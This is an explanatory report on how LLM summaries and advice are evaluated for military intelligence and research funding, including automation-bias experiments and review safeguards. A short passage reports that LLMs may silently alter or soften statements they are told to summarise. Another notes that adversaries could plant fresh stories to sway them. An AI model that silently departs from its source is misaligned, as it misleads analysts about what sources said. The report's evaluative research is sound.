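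The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which works with the National Security Agency, tried a different standard for judging summaries. In *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* (2025), researchers asked intelligence analysts what they remembered of a document one day after reading it and compared their answers with automatic summaries. They reasoned that a good summary should keep what an analyst would keep. The memories and summaries were comparable enough to continue the work, but this was a feasibility study, and the researchers thought the method probably needed changes.

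### How HemingwAI scores an answer

Keith's method needs a human answer for every question, which is impractical in daily work. Adams and Banerjee (2026), in *HemingwAI*, describe software that checks an LLM's answer against reference documents instead. They work for ASRC Federal, a US government contractor, which designed the tool for military users. It works in these steps:

1. A filter rejects questions outside the subject of the document collection.
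2. An LLM answers the question using RAG.
3. The software breaks the answer into claims. Each claim is a "triplet", which normally means two things and the relation between them, such as "division, commands, brigade".
4. For each claim, it searches the reference documents again and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
5. It divides the number of supported claims by the total. In one example the documents supported 18 of 22 claims, so the "confidence score" was 81.8 per cent.
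6. A small language model rates the answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity.
7. The user sees the answer with supported claims in green and contradicted ones in yellow, and can click through to the page of the source.

The term "confidence score" is misleading, because 81.8 per cent is the share of the answer's claims that the documents support, not the probability that the answer is right. The other four claims could be false, or true but missing from the documents. Every claim also counts equally, whether it concerns the date of an attack or the title of a manual. Omissions do not lower the score, so an answer whose only claim was trivial but supported would get 100 per cent. The completeness rating is meant to catch such answers, but a language model generates that rating.

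The method also treats the reference documents as true. This works for Army manuals because they define Army doctrine. But if the reference documents were reports from human sources, an LLM could repeat an informant's lie and the software would mark the claim as supported.

Adams and Banerjee first tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 questions, each with an answer, a reference passage and a label for whether the answer contains a hallucination. They compared HemingwAI with Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, which they asked only whether each answer contained a hallucination. In random runs of 100 questions, HemingwAI was 11 to 21 per cent better at telling correct answers from hallucinations. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly eight to ten percentage points. HemingwAI itself runs on Llama 3.2 by default, so the comparison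 suggests that its extra steps help a small model. It does not show that they would beat a current large model asked the same question directly.

In the second test, the company's own military experts asked the system questions about a set of Army publications. One question was how the 2025 edition of an operations manual differed from the 2022 edition in its treatment of intelligence preparation. HemingwAI traced every claim in the answer to a source, and the experts confirmed that the checks were correct. During a live demonstration, the LLM expanded PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked the error and linked to the correct term, priority intelligence requirement. Adams and Banerjee report "strong alignment" between the tool and the experts, but they do not say how many questions were asked or how many errors the tool caught or missed. The experts were also not independent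 judges, because they had met the developers regularly throughout the project.

Other research gives a rough idea of how often such a checker makes mistakes. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), one person and several LLMs each judged whether 492 sentences from summaries were faithful to the source. The most accurate LLM disagreed with the person on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences, and the least accurate on up to 29 per cent. At a 10 per cent error rate, a checker would misjudge about two of the 22 claims in HemingwAI's example. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood found that LLMs wrote good short descriptions of hotels but were unreliable judges of them. Counting shared words often tracked human judgement better than more complex methods did.

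For these reasons, the link to the source page is probably the most useful part of HemingwAI. The company's experts asked for it after an early version identified the right manual but left them to search several hundred pages. With the link, a reader can check a claim in seconds without trusting the score.

### Reports that look complete

Disaster situation reports resemble military intelligence reports in some ways. They are dated, they name their sources and people use them to decide where to send help. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 reports by humanitarian organisations with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from samples of up to 400 tweets a day. The reports covered three hurricanes or cyclones, an earthquake and a flood.

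Kumar listed 15 kinds of information that professional reports contain, such as casualties, damage and blocked roads, and used other LLMs to judge whether each kind was present. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best set of LLM reports scored 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second LLM judge scored the professional reports higher, 0.845 to 0.819.

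However, the LLM reports on the three storms contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the numbers in official reports from the same day. They also stated their date, issuing organisation and authority less often than professional reports did. The numbers were missing mainly because most official figures never appeared in the tweets. Kumar checked 50 figures that the software had marked as absent from the tweets and confirmed that 45 were absent, so a stronger LLM could not have found them either. A military analyst would face the same problem with an LLM that could search only one of several networks. Its report might have a paragraph under every heading and still lack facts held on the other networks.

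Automatic scores may not show how complete a report is. Reports that covered more of Kumar's 15 kinds of information tended to get lower scores on BERTScore, a common measure of how similar a text is to a reference text. An agency that chose software by BERTScore could end up with less complete reports.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tested LLMs on tasks modelled on the work of analysts who study hackers. The LLMs had to pick relevant articles from a set of 488, search further sources and draft a structured report. The test used analysts' criteria, including accuracy and suitable expressions of confidence, instead of the usual automatic scores. The models did adequately at picking articles and got worse at each later stage, according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*. None, including models of the GPT-4 class, drafted complex attributions (findings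 about who was behind an attack) well enough for analysts to accept. This pattern fits the distinction between finding information and weighing it, though current models may do better and the test reflects one organisation's way of working.

LLMs also often add unsupported claims. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one person scored a sample of 51 LLM summaries of clinical trials from 1 to 3, where 3 meant fully faithful. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and next lowest on factual accuracy, averaging 2.29. A second scorer might have been more lenient.

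Liu and colleagues found that human writers more often add outside information on purpose, to give context, while LLMs more often make it up. A test that counts everything absent from the source as an error therefore penalises human writers for legitimate additions. This would be especially unfair to intelligence analysts, whose rules require them to add their own judgements and label them as such.

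### Conflicting sources

Most tests of AI summaries use clean, truthful documents. But intelligence sources are often incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory, as *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

*ConflictScore* (2026) tested how GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B handle disagreement between sources. For each of 100 subjects, the models had to write a three-paragraph report from passages that contradicted one another. They often committed to one side. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute statements and point out conflicts improved the reports only modestly. These are small models, and larger ones may handle conflict better. But an agency that wants fast, cheap summaries may well choose a small one.

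When sources conflict, an LLM may choose between them for poor reasons. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested LLMs on artificial cases in which written summaries, figures and forecasts from other software pointed to different conclusions. The LLMs favoured newer evidence more consistently than evidence labelled as reliable, and forecasts from outside tools sometimes outweighed direct evidence. In the landing ships example, an LLM might favour a rumour from this morning over a well-sourced report from yesterday. An adversary could exploit this tendency by planting a new story.

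The Princeton senior thesis *Trust but Verify* (April 2026) tested a whole system rather than isolated questions. It argues that intelligence work differs from ordinary LLM use in more than its stakes, and proposes design principles to address the differences. The system's design affected the quality of its results. The system had trouble with adversarial posts and was weak at producing analysis. The second weakness is consistent with the hacking test's finding that analysis is harder for LLMs than collecting and sorting. Evidence from one student's system cannot show how well a professionally built one would perform.

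*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, which is meant to make LLMs helpful and harmless, can lead them to silently depart from a text they are told to summarise. An intelligence summary must report an adversary's false or offensive statement as the adversary made it. If an LLM corrects or softens the statement, the reader is misled about what the adversary said, even if the new version is closer to the facts.

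### Long files and other languages

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compiled eight sets of long documents with human-checked summaries to study how LLMs' neglect of the middle of long inputs affects the faithfulness of their summaries. An intelligence office could run a simple version of the test by moving one important report from the start of a file to the middle and checking whether the summary still includes it.

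The largest recent test of reports from foreign-language sources was part of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 teams submitted 125 sets of results, most from systems that searched news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian or wrote reports from it. According to *CoverageBench*, human assessors wrote questions and answers that a good report should cover, and checked whether each report's cited sources supported its sentences. This design is a good model for intelligence agencies because it measures omissions as well as false statements.

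LLMs can learn from enormous amounts of online text in all four languages. Armed forces also need Pashto, Somali and Tigrinya, which have much less text online, and accuracy in Russian does not reliably predict accuracy in those languages. Checking is also hardest in such languages, because few supervisors can read the original. Intercepted speech adds the difficulties of dialect, slang and poor audio.

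### Compliance with tradecraft standards

Nobody appears to have published how often LLM reports comply with the tradecraft standards. *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* poses a broader version of Air University's earlier question about verifying compliance. The page offers two studies in response. One is Keith's thesis, which measured agreement about war aims, not compliance. The other is a 2025 paper by Captain Jonathan Nicholson, who favoured RAG but wanted the military to delay wide deployment of LLMs until research had solved their cost, data and security problems. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025.

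In 2024 the Belfer Center addressed two of the nine standards: separating reported information from analysts' judgements and analysing alternatives. It also called for an update to Directive 203 to clarify who owns an analysis written with help from AI. Michael Perry, an Air Force officer, published a paper in March 2026 with the same title as the Princeton student's, *Trust but Verify*. Perry ranked LLMs for military use by weighting their results on TrustLLM, a set of general tests of qualities such as truthfulness, safety and privacy. A good TrustLLM result does not show that a model can describe its sources or explain its uncertainty in an intelligence report. Perry acknowledged that existing tests measure transparency and accountability poorly, and proposed a new score for whether statements can be traced to their sources.

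The intelligence agencies could use their existing staff to measure compliance with the standards. Their reviewers already grade samples of finished reports against the standards, and could grade LLM drafts and human drafts without knowing which was which. Software could check a few of the rules, such as the ban on putting a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, but only an experienced reader could judge whether a report had considered the right alternatives.

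### From single statements to whole reports

Most of these tests give an average score for single answers, but a commander needs the whole of one report to be right, and the next one too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much average accuracy can differ from consistent accuracy. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

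The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. The same five could solve every group when given four chances, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably. One good answer about a document therefore gives an analyst only limited evidence that the next will be good.

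These percentages are not error rates for intelligence work. Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions because at least one model had failed them, which makes the exam harder. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results are more worrying for people who label satellite images than for those who summarise text.

Small error rates add up over a report. Suppose a report contains 30 statements and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 per cent. If a reviewer catches and corrects four errors in five, the chance that a statement is still wrong falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the chance of a report without errors rises to 89 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

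| Chance that each statement is right | Reports without errors, no review | Reports without errors, reviewer catches four in five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 74% |
| 98% | 55% | 89% |
| 99% | 74% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99% |

In the 98 per cent case, about 11 in every 100 reports still contain a mistake even with the reviewer. The calculation also does not count omissions, since it covers only statements the LLM wrote.

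In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 30 statements come from three sources, ten from each, and the LLM has a 2 per cent chance of misreading any one source completely. The average number of errors per report is still 0.6, but 94 per cent of reports are free of errors before review, and each of the others contains at least ten. An agency that knew only the average could not tell whether errors were spread across many reports or concentrated in a few.

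The reviewer's mistakes may not be independent of the LLM's either. A reviewer who checks numbers against the source may catch nearly all wrong numbers but hardly any mistranslations, and a planted report that has misled the LLM may mislead the reviewer too. The catch rate of four in five used here is an assumption, and experiments with human reviewers are needed to measure the real rate.

Using a second LLM as the reviewer does not remove the problem, because different models often fail on the same questions. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on the same 255 puzzles, and their scores ranged from 28 to 75 per cent. Even if every model had scored only 28 per cent, independent errors would have left about 13 puzzles that none of them solved. The actual number was 17. Puzzles differ from intelligence reports, but an agency should measure how often its second model catches the first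 one's errors before counting it as a separate check.

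## Experiments on people working with AI advice

The earlier 30-statement example relied on the assumption that reviewers catch four errors in five. Only experiments with people can show whether they do, and few researchers have run such experiments with intelligence staff. None of the papers covered by *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* tested whether AI support made decisions more accurate, faster or better calibrated. Most of the evidence comes from students, cadets and people in other professions.

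### The deepCOM experiment

The nearest thing to a direct test took place in Germany. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, randomly assigned 30 soldiers to do a realistic analysis task with or without an AI tool called deepCOM. The soldiers were aged 20 to 33 and came from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies. The team excluded one for technical reasons, leaving 14 with the AI and 15 without. Three of the four researchers worked at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and the fourth at Aleph Alpha, the company that developed deepCOM.

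The soldiers had to brief a military leader on the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, which killed at least 86 people on 4 April 2017. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas. Syria, Russia and Iran said it had escaped when conventional bombs hit an insurgent store. Both groups of soldiers had the same 50 news articles. All of the articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were useful. Another third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest had nothing to do with it.

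With deepCOM, a soldier could type a full question and get an answer and the passage it came from. The software also shortened each paragraph to one sentence and labelled people, places, organisations and times. The other group used the same screen with a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph. This is a fair comparison for many military analysts, because their secure systems often have only keyword search. An office with a better search engine would probably gain less from deepCOM.

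The soldiers spent 25 minutes answering questions in their own words, such as who controlled the area and how Russia reacted to the American missile strike that followed. They cited at least one source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were, such as that Syria would admit some responsibility, and how confident they were in each rating. Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without AI or a time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The researchers used the analysts' answers as the marking key.

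| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the questions (higher is better) | 18.2 | 11.5 | 1.1 |
| Distance from the experts' probability ratings (lower is better) | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.7 |
| Distance from the experts' confidence ratings (lower is better) | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.2 |

The soldiers with AI scored 59 per cent higher on the questions. The last column gives standardised effect sizes, which are the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread within them. Nitzl and colleagues do not report these, so they are calculated here from the published averages and standard deviations. The effect of 1.1 is large by the usual conventions in psychology, but it is imprecise because with 29 people the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 points. The result for probabilities is weaker. It is just significant by the usual threshold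 in the researchers' test (p = 0.047), but an ordinary t-test on the same averages gives a p-value of about 0.06. The difference in confidence ratings could easily be due to chance.

AI helped most with questions that had short factual answers. On questions that needed an argument, the two groups did not differ significantly. This fits tests in which LLMs working alone were better at finding information than at weighing it. But two of the three blocks of harder questions came near the end, when both groups were running out of time, so time pressure may also partly explain the result.

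Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other countries had taken part in the American strike, and the other asked what pointed to a conventional explosion without any release of gas. The correct answers were "none" and "nothing". The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. Nitzl and colleagues do not report separately how many soldiers copied those answers, which would have been a direct measure of automation bias in intelligence work.

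An earlier version of the paper, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024), *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, includes a sample of deepCOM's summaries. The original sentence described an air strike on "the small rebel-held town" that released an unidentified gas on Tuesday morning. The summary kept the air strike, the town's name and the gas. Nothing in it is false, but it omitted "rebel-held", which participants needed to answer a test question about who controlled the area.

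In a survey afterwards, the soldiers who had used deepCOM rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness in military analysis, the AI search 3.4 and the labels 3.1. Three of them had stopped using the labels because of errors such as people marked as places. Unlike these errors, anything the summaries left out was invisible to the soldiers.

The study has other limits, several of which Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge. They used one scenario, only text and only 50 articles, and they tested the three AI functions together, so it is unclear which one helped. They do not say whether the people who marked the answers knew which group had written them. Answers that agreed with the experts could also still be wrong, especially about whether Syria would later admit something. The researchers suggest that AI saves time because the experts took almost four hours and the soldiers with AI took 30 minutes.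 But every soldier had 30 minutes, with or without AI, and the experts had no reason to hurry.

deepCOM was a demonstrator from 2024 or earlier, and LLMs have improved a great deal since. A current tool would probably find facts better and might recognise a trick question. Whether soldiers would catch more of its remaining errors is a separate matter, and the experiment gives no reason to assume that they would.

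### Richer reports, worse forecasts

*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025), a much larger study of financial analysts, found that AI can improve a report while harming the judgement in it. In December 2023 the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform at no extra cost to subscribers. The study compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other suppliers, before and after the change. It covered 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024.

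After the change, the FactSet reports drew on 26 per cent more sources, covered 24 per cent more topics and used 21 per cent more methods of analysis. They also came out sooner after companies announced their earnings. But the reports' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. The decline in accuracy was concentrated among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day.

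Xue and colleagues then trained a forecasting program on the information in the same reports. Its accuracy did not fall, even for the busy analysts' reports. They conclude that the information was as good as before and that the analysts lacked the attention to process it. This was not a randomised experiment, and the researchers could see who cited FactSet but not who used the assistant. They found no similar shift among users of three rival platforms, which makes an industry-wide trend a less likely explanation.

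Stock forecasts are easier to check than most intelligence judgements because the company soon publishes the true figure. An intelligence office whose reports became richer but less accurate might not find out for years.

### Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers need to measure both, because an analyst who ignores all AI advice will never accept a wrong answer but will also get no benefit from the AI.

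Relying too little on a system can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each.

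In most rounds, the participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In the remaining rounds, the participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know nothing or a lot. People who were better at the task also changed their answer less often after AI advice. The rate was 18 per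 cent for those who had got every practice round right and more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

The main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a rate of 25 per cent shows how willing people were to defer to the AI, not how often they made errors. Accuracy gives better evidence that a background in AI helps. Among participants who had done badly during practice, it rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

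Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and analysed right and wrong AI advice separately. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university, and counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in about 8 per cent of rounds and civilians in about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and other differences. The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

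Participants may have been less careful than the figures of 8 and 18 per cent suggest. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who had already chosen the wrong one could not switch to it.

Cadets and civilians apparently rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, but those numbers are doubtful. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected the advice. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about under-reliance, though it is good evidence about over-reliance.

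Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' lower rate of over-reliance, though they say they cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was human made little difference. Staff can take a tool's quality into account at work only if somebody tells them how well it has performed.

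Professional experience gave less protection against wrong AI advice in an experiment with tutors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching, and some of the participants saw AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw it answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time and members of the public 75.5 per cent. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the AI caused some of the errors.

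Average accuracy can improve even when AI advice does this kind of harm. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered a question, read an AI's analysis and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. Yet all but one of the models led a non-trivial number of people to change a right answer to a wrong one. A gain of 12 people in 100 could mean that the AI corrected 12 and misled nobody, or that it corrected 20 and misled eight.

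The experiments do not give a single catch rate to replace the assumed four in five, because the rate depends heavily on the task and on how the researchers count. Cadets resisted wrong advice in more than nine rounds out of ten, while tutors given a wrong label answered correctly only about a third of the time. The experiments also do not cover errors that people miss because the AI never mentioned them. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not test such omissions.

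### The argument from a human signature

Agencies usually answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will make the final decision. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, plans to put AI "co-workers" on all its analytic platforms, according to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows* on the trade site Techstrong.ai. These co-workers would draft assessments and identify patterns, while human officers would still make the final judgement.

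Nobody can discipline an LLM or call it to testify, but an officer who signs a report can be made to explain it. It is fair to hold the officer responsible for what the report says only if they had a real chance to correct or stop it. That requires time to check the report, access to the sources, the ability to spot errors and the freedom to disagree. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) raises the concern that over-reliance can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

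Time to check is often the first thing reviewers lose. The seven German experts needed almost four hours to answer questions about 50 articles, and a reviewer looking for omissions in someone else's answers would have to do much of that reading again. Checking only what a report says is quicker, but 30 statements at two minutes each still take an hour. The financial analysts became less accurate when they were busiest. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an opinion piece in the CIA's journal, Debora Pfaff (2026) warns that intelligence analysts under time pressure may accept AI text uncritically. If an agency uses AI to produce more reports with the same number of supervisors, each supervisor will have less time per report.

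Access to sources is easier to arrange, and deepCOM provided it with every answer, but people may not read them. *VisPile* (2025) describes a tool for exploring large sets of documents with an LLM, which six US intelligence analysts each tried for an hour. All six were concerned about whether they could trust the software and wanted to trace its output to the documents. Yet they mainly tried the features that helped them avoid reading, and one said there were "a lot of features for not reading documents" and wanted to use them. This is reasonable, since software that obliges analysts to read everything saves them very little, but it makes a signature on the resulting report weak evidence that anyone opened the sources.

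The experiments on wrong advice show that people can miss an error even when they have the evidence to spot it. The civilians in the aircraft experiment had a guide to the right answer and still switched to a wrong one in about 18 per cent of the rounds in which the AI was wrong. Real tools may be harder to supervise than the experimental one, which gave wrong advice about half the time. Lyell and Coiera (2016), whom Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As LLMs improve, reviewers may therefore see fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them. The total number of missed errors, which is what matters to an agency, could still fall.

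AI advice can also mislead a reviewer even when every sentence in it is true. Some participants in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment* seem to have changed their answers because the AI stressed one striking detail or described a bad outcome vividly. A threat assessment that dwells on a possible attack could have the same effect, and checking each sentence against its source would not reveal the problem.

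The experiments provide almost no evidence about freedom to disagree, because their participants had no commander waiting and lost nothing by overruling the AI. Some evidence comes from two accidents in 2003 that involved Patriot air-defence units and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An operator in that position is formally free to object but has to go against the unit's routine to do so.

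The way people assign blame may add to the pressure to agree with the AI. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A reviewer who deletes a correct AI warning has taken an action that an inquiry can identify, while one who lets a false warning through has gone along with the system. If supervisors blame the first mistake more, agreeing with the AI will be safer for a reviewer's career.

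Supporters of human sign-off can argue that a signature does some good even in poor conditions, because people who expect to answer for a report have a reason to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support, noting that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. But even a motivated reviewer can't properly check a report in 90 seconds without sources, so in that case the signature mainly determines who takes the blame.

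### Training, sources, audits and judging first

There is direct evidence that training helps intelligence analysts, though with a different task. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, showed 32 US government analysts a series of photographs and AI-generated images and asked which were real. Each analyst judged 40 images, took a 30-minute lesson and then judged 40 different ones. Half saw one set first and half saw the other, so an easier set could not explain the result. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent, with a margin of error from about 3 to 15 points.

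Earlier courses had often taught people to suspect everything, so they spotted more fakes but also rejected more real pictures. In this experiment, most of the gain came from real pictures, on which accuracy rose by 14 points. However, the second test immediately followed the lesson, so the experiment cannot show whether the skill lasts. No group took both tests without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Spotting a fake image is also different from noticing that a summary has left out a source's doubts.

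Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to be careful with very short courses on AI. If people with a little knowledge defer to AI the most, an hour's introduction could move some staff from suspicion to overconfidence. Practice on drafts with known errors would probably teach reviewers more than a lecture on how LLMs work. Reviewers also need to keep their skill at analysing without AI. The RAND report *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) advises the US Air Force to plan for the loss of that skill and suggests developing datasets for analysts to train on.

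Showing sources helps when it makes the AI's output easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, briefly reviews research on how people use AI advice. According to the review, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the right page of a manual meets that condition, but another paragraph of AI reasoning may not. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted others' incomes or risk of reoffending with help from an AI model, and adding an LLM's written analysis made no significant difference to over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy.

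Source links can make a wrong answer more convincing when the linked passage looks relevant. deepCOM attached passages to its answers, but its search still failed on both trick questions.

In a sampling audit, an agency takes a random sample of finished reports and has someone with enough time check them thoroughly, so that it does not rely on every reviewer to catch every error. Pfaff recommends audit logs, validation steps and reviews of cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. The rarer the errors, the larger the sample has to be. If 2 per cent of reports contain a serious error, an auditor who checks 200 will find about four and has only a 2 per cent chance of finding none. If the rate is one in a thousand, the same auditor has an 82 per cent chance of finding no errors and may wrongly conclude that there are none.

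An agency could also plant known errors in some drafts and count how many its reviewers catch before the drafts leave the office. This would measure the catch rate for its own staff, tools and deadlines, which no published experiment can do. Audits do little to help a commander who has already acted on a bad report, but they can show managers which kinds of report need a slower check.

The last remedy is to have analysts write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions, and according to the review in *Trusting the Tool*, this one reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remained in the experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and their colleagues, where cadets accepted wrong advice in 8 per cent of rounds and civilians in 18 per cent even though every participant had answered before seeing the advice. An analyst who opens an AI draft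 first may well do worse, although these experiments did not test that.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts that made people stop and think about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People whose prompt dealt with the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those given "what if" questions missed them most often. The difference was significant but small, and it partly depended on who the participants were.

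Judging first also takes time, because analysts have to read enough of the material to form a view. For a routine summary of foreign news, this reading would cancel most of the benefit of using an LLM. Judging first makes more sense for important assessments, where the analyst will read the main sources anyway. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has a programme along these lines called *REASON*. Its software comments on a report as the analyst writes it, pointing out evidence the analyst has not considered and which alternative explanations have the strongest support. The analyst reasons first and uses the AI to look for omissions, which human reviewers are badly placed to find.

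If the agency keeps the analyst's written first judgement, an auditor can also compare it with the AI's output and the final report to see whether the analyst changed position, in which direction and for what stated reason. Without it, the auditor cannot tell from the report whether the analyst independently agreed with the AI or simply accepted its draft.

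## AI in choosing research topics and scoring proposals

Research offices have less evidence for checking an AI's advice than intelligence offices do. If an AI predicts that a navy's landing ships will sail, an intelligence office can see whether they do. But a proposal for a better battery may take ten years to succeed or fail, and nobody finds out what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Researchers who test AI on this work therefore usually compare its choices with people's, which are also unreliable.

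### Mapping what scientists are working on

Software can show a funder which subjects scientists are studying and where the funder's money goes. It converts the title and abstract of each paper, patent and past grant into a list of numbers, either by counting words or with an embedding model like those used in RAG. The software then groups documents with similar lists, and a person or an LLM names each group. The number of documents in a group each year shows whether the subject is growing. If the funder adds its own grants to the same groups, it can see which subjects it spends little or nothing on.

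The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has used simple text-matching software on grant applications since 2009. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Use Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Government Grant Data*, the software makes a "fingerprint" of each application, which lists the terms in its title, abstract and aims and how often each appears. A project goes into a spending category if its fingerprint matches that category's terms. The system replaced a manual process and saves about $30 million a year in staff time. NIH staff also compare the fingerprints of applications with those of possible reviewers to make sure somebody on the panel knows the subject.

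The Federation wants every federal science agency to apply newer AI to its whole archive of applications. The government makes about 100,000 research awards a year, which would take one employee more than eight years to review at ten minutes each. Software could show staff that two offices are paying for work on the same protein, or help a reviewer compare a proposal with existing projects without relying on memory. The Federation says agencies should test such tools before using them widely, and should also test how the tools affect their users.

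Maps of research are easy to misread. A subject may seem to be growing because researchers have given old work a fashionable name. A gap may be a missed opportunity, a dead end that specialists abandoned years ago or, in military research, work whose results are secret. The Federation points out that the NIH's public search tool covers only funded projects. An applicant who finds nothing similar can't tell whether the idea is new or the agency keeps rejecting it.

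### A thin military record

Little public information appears to exist on armed forces using AI to choose research topics, whether in the United States, Britain or NATO, and most of it concerns prototypes and studies of trends. In the early 2010s IARPA ran a programme called FUSE to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents. NATO's Science and Technology Organization based its 2023 report on technology trends partly on computer analysis of publications. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, carried out a proof of principle for software that extracts a technology's key performance figures from large collections of documents. An official could use such figures to track improvements in a sensor's range, for example, without reading every report. None of these examples shows that software changed what an armed force decided to fund.

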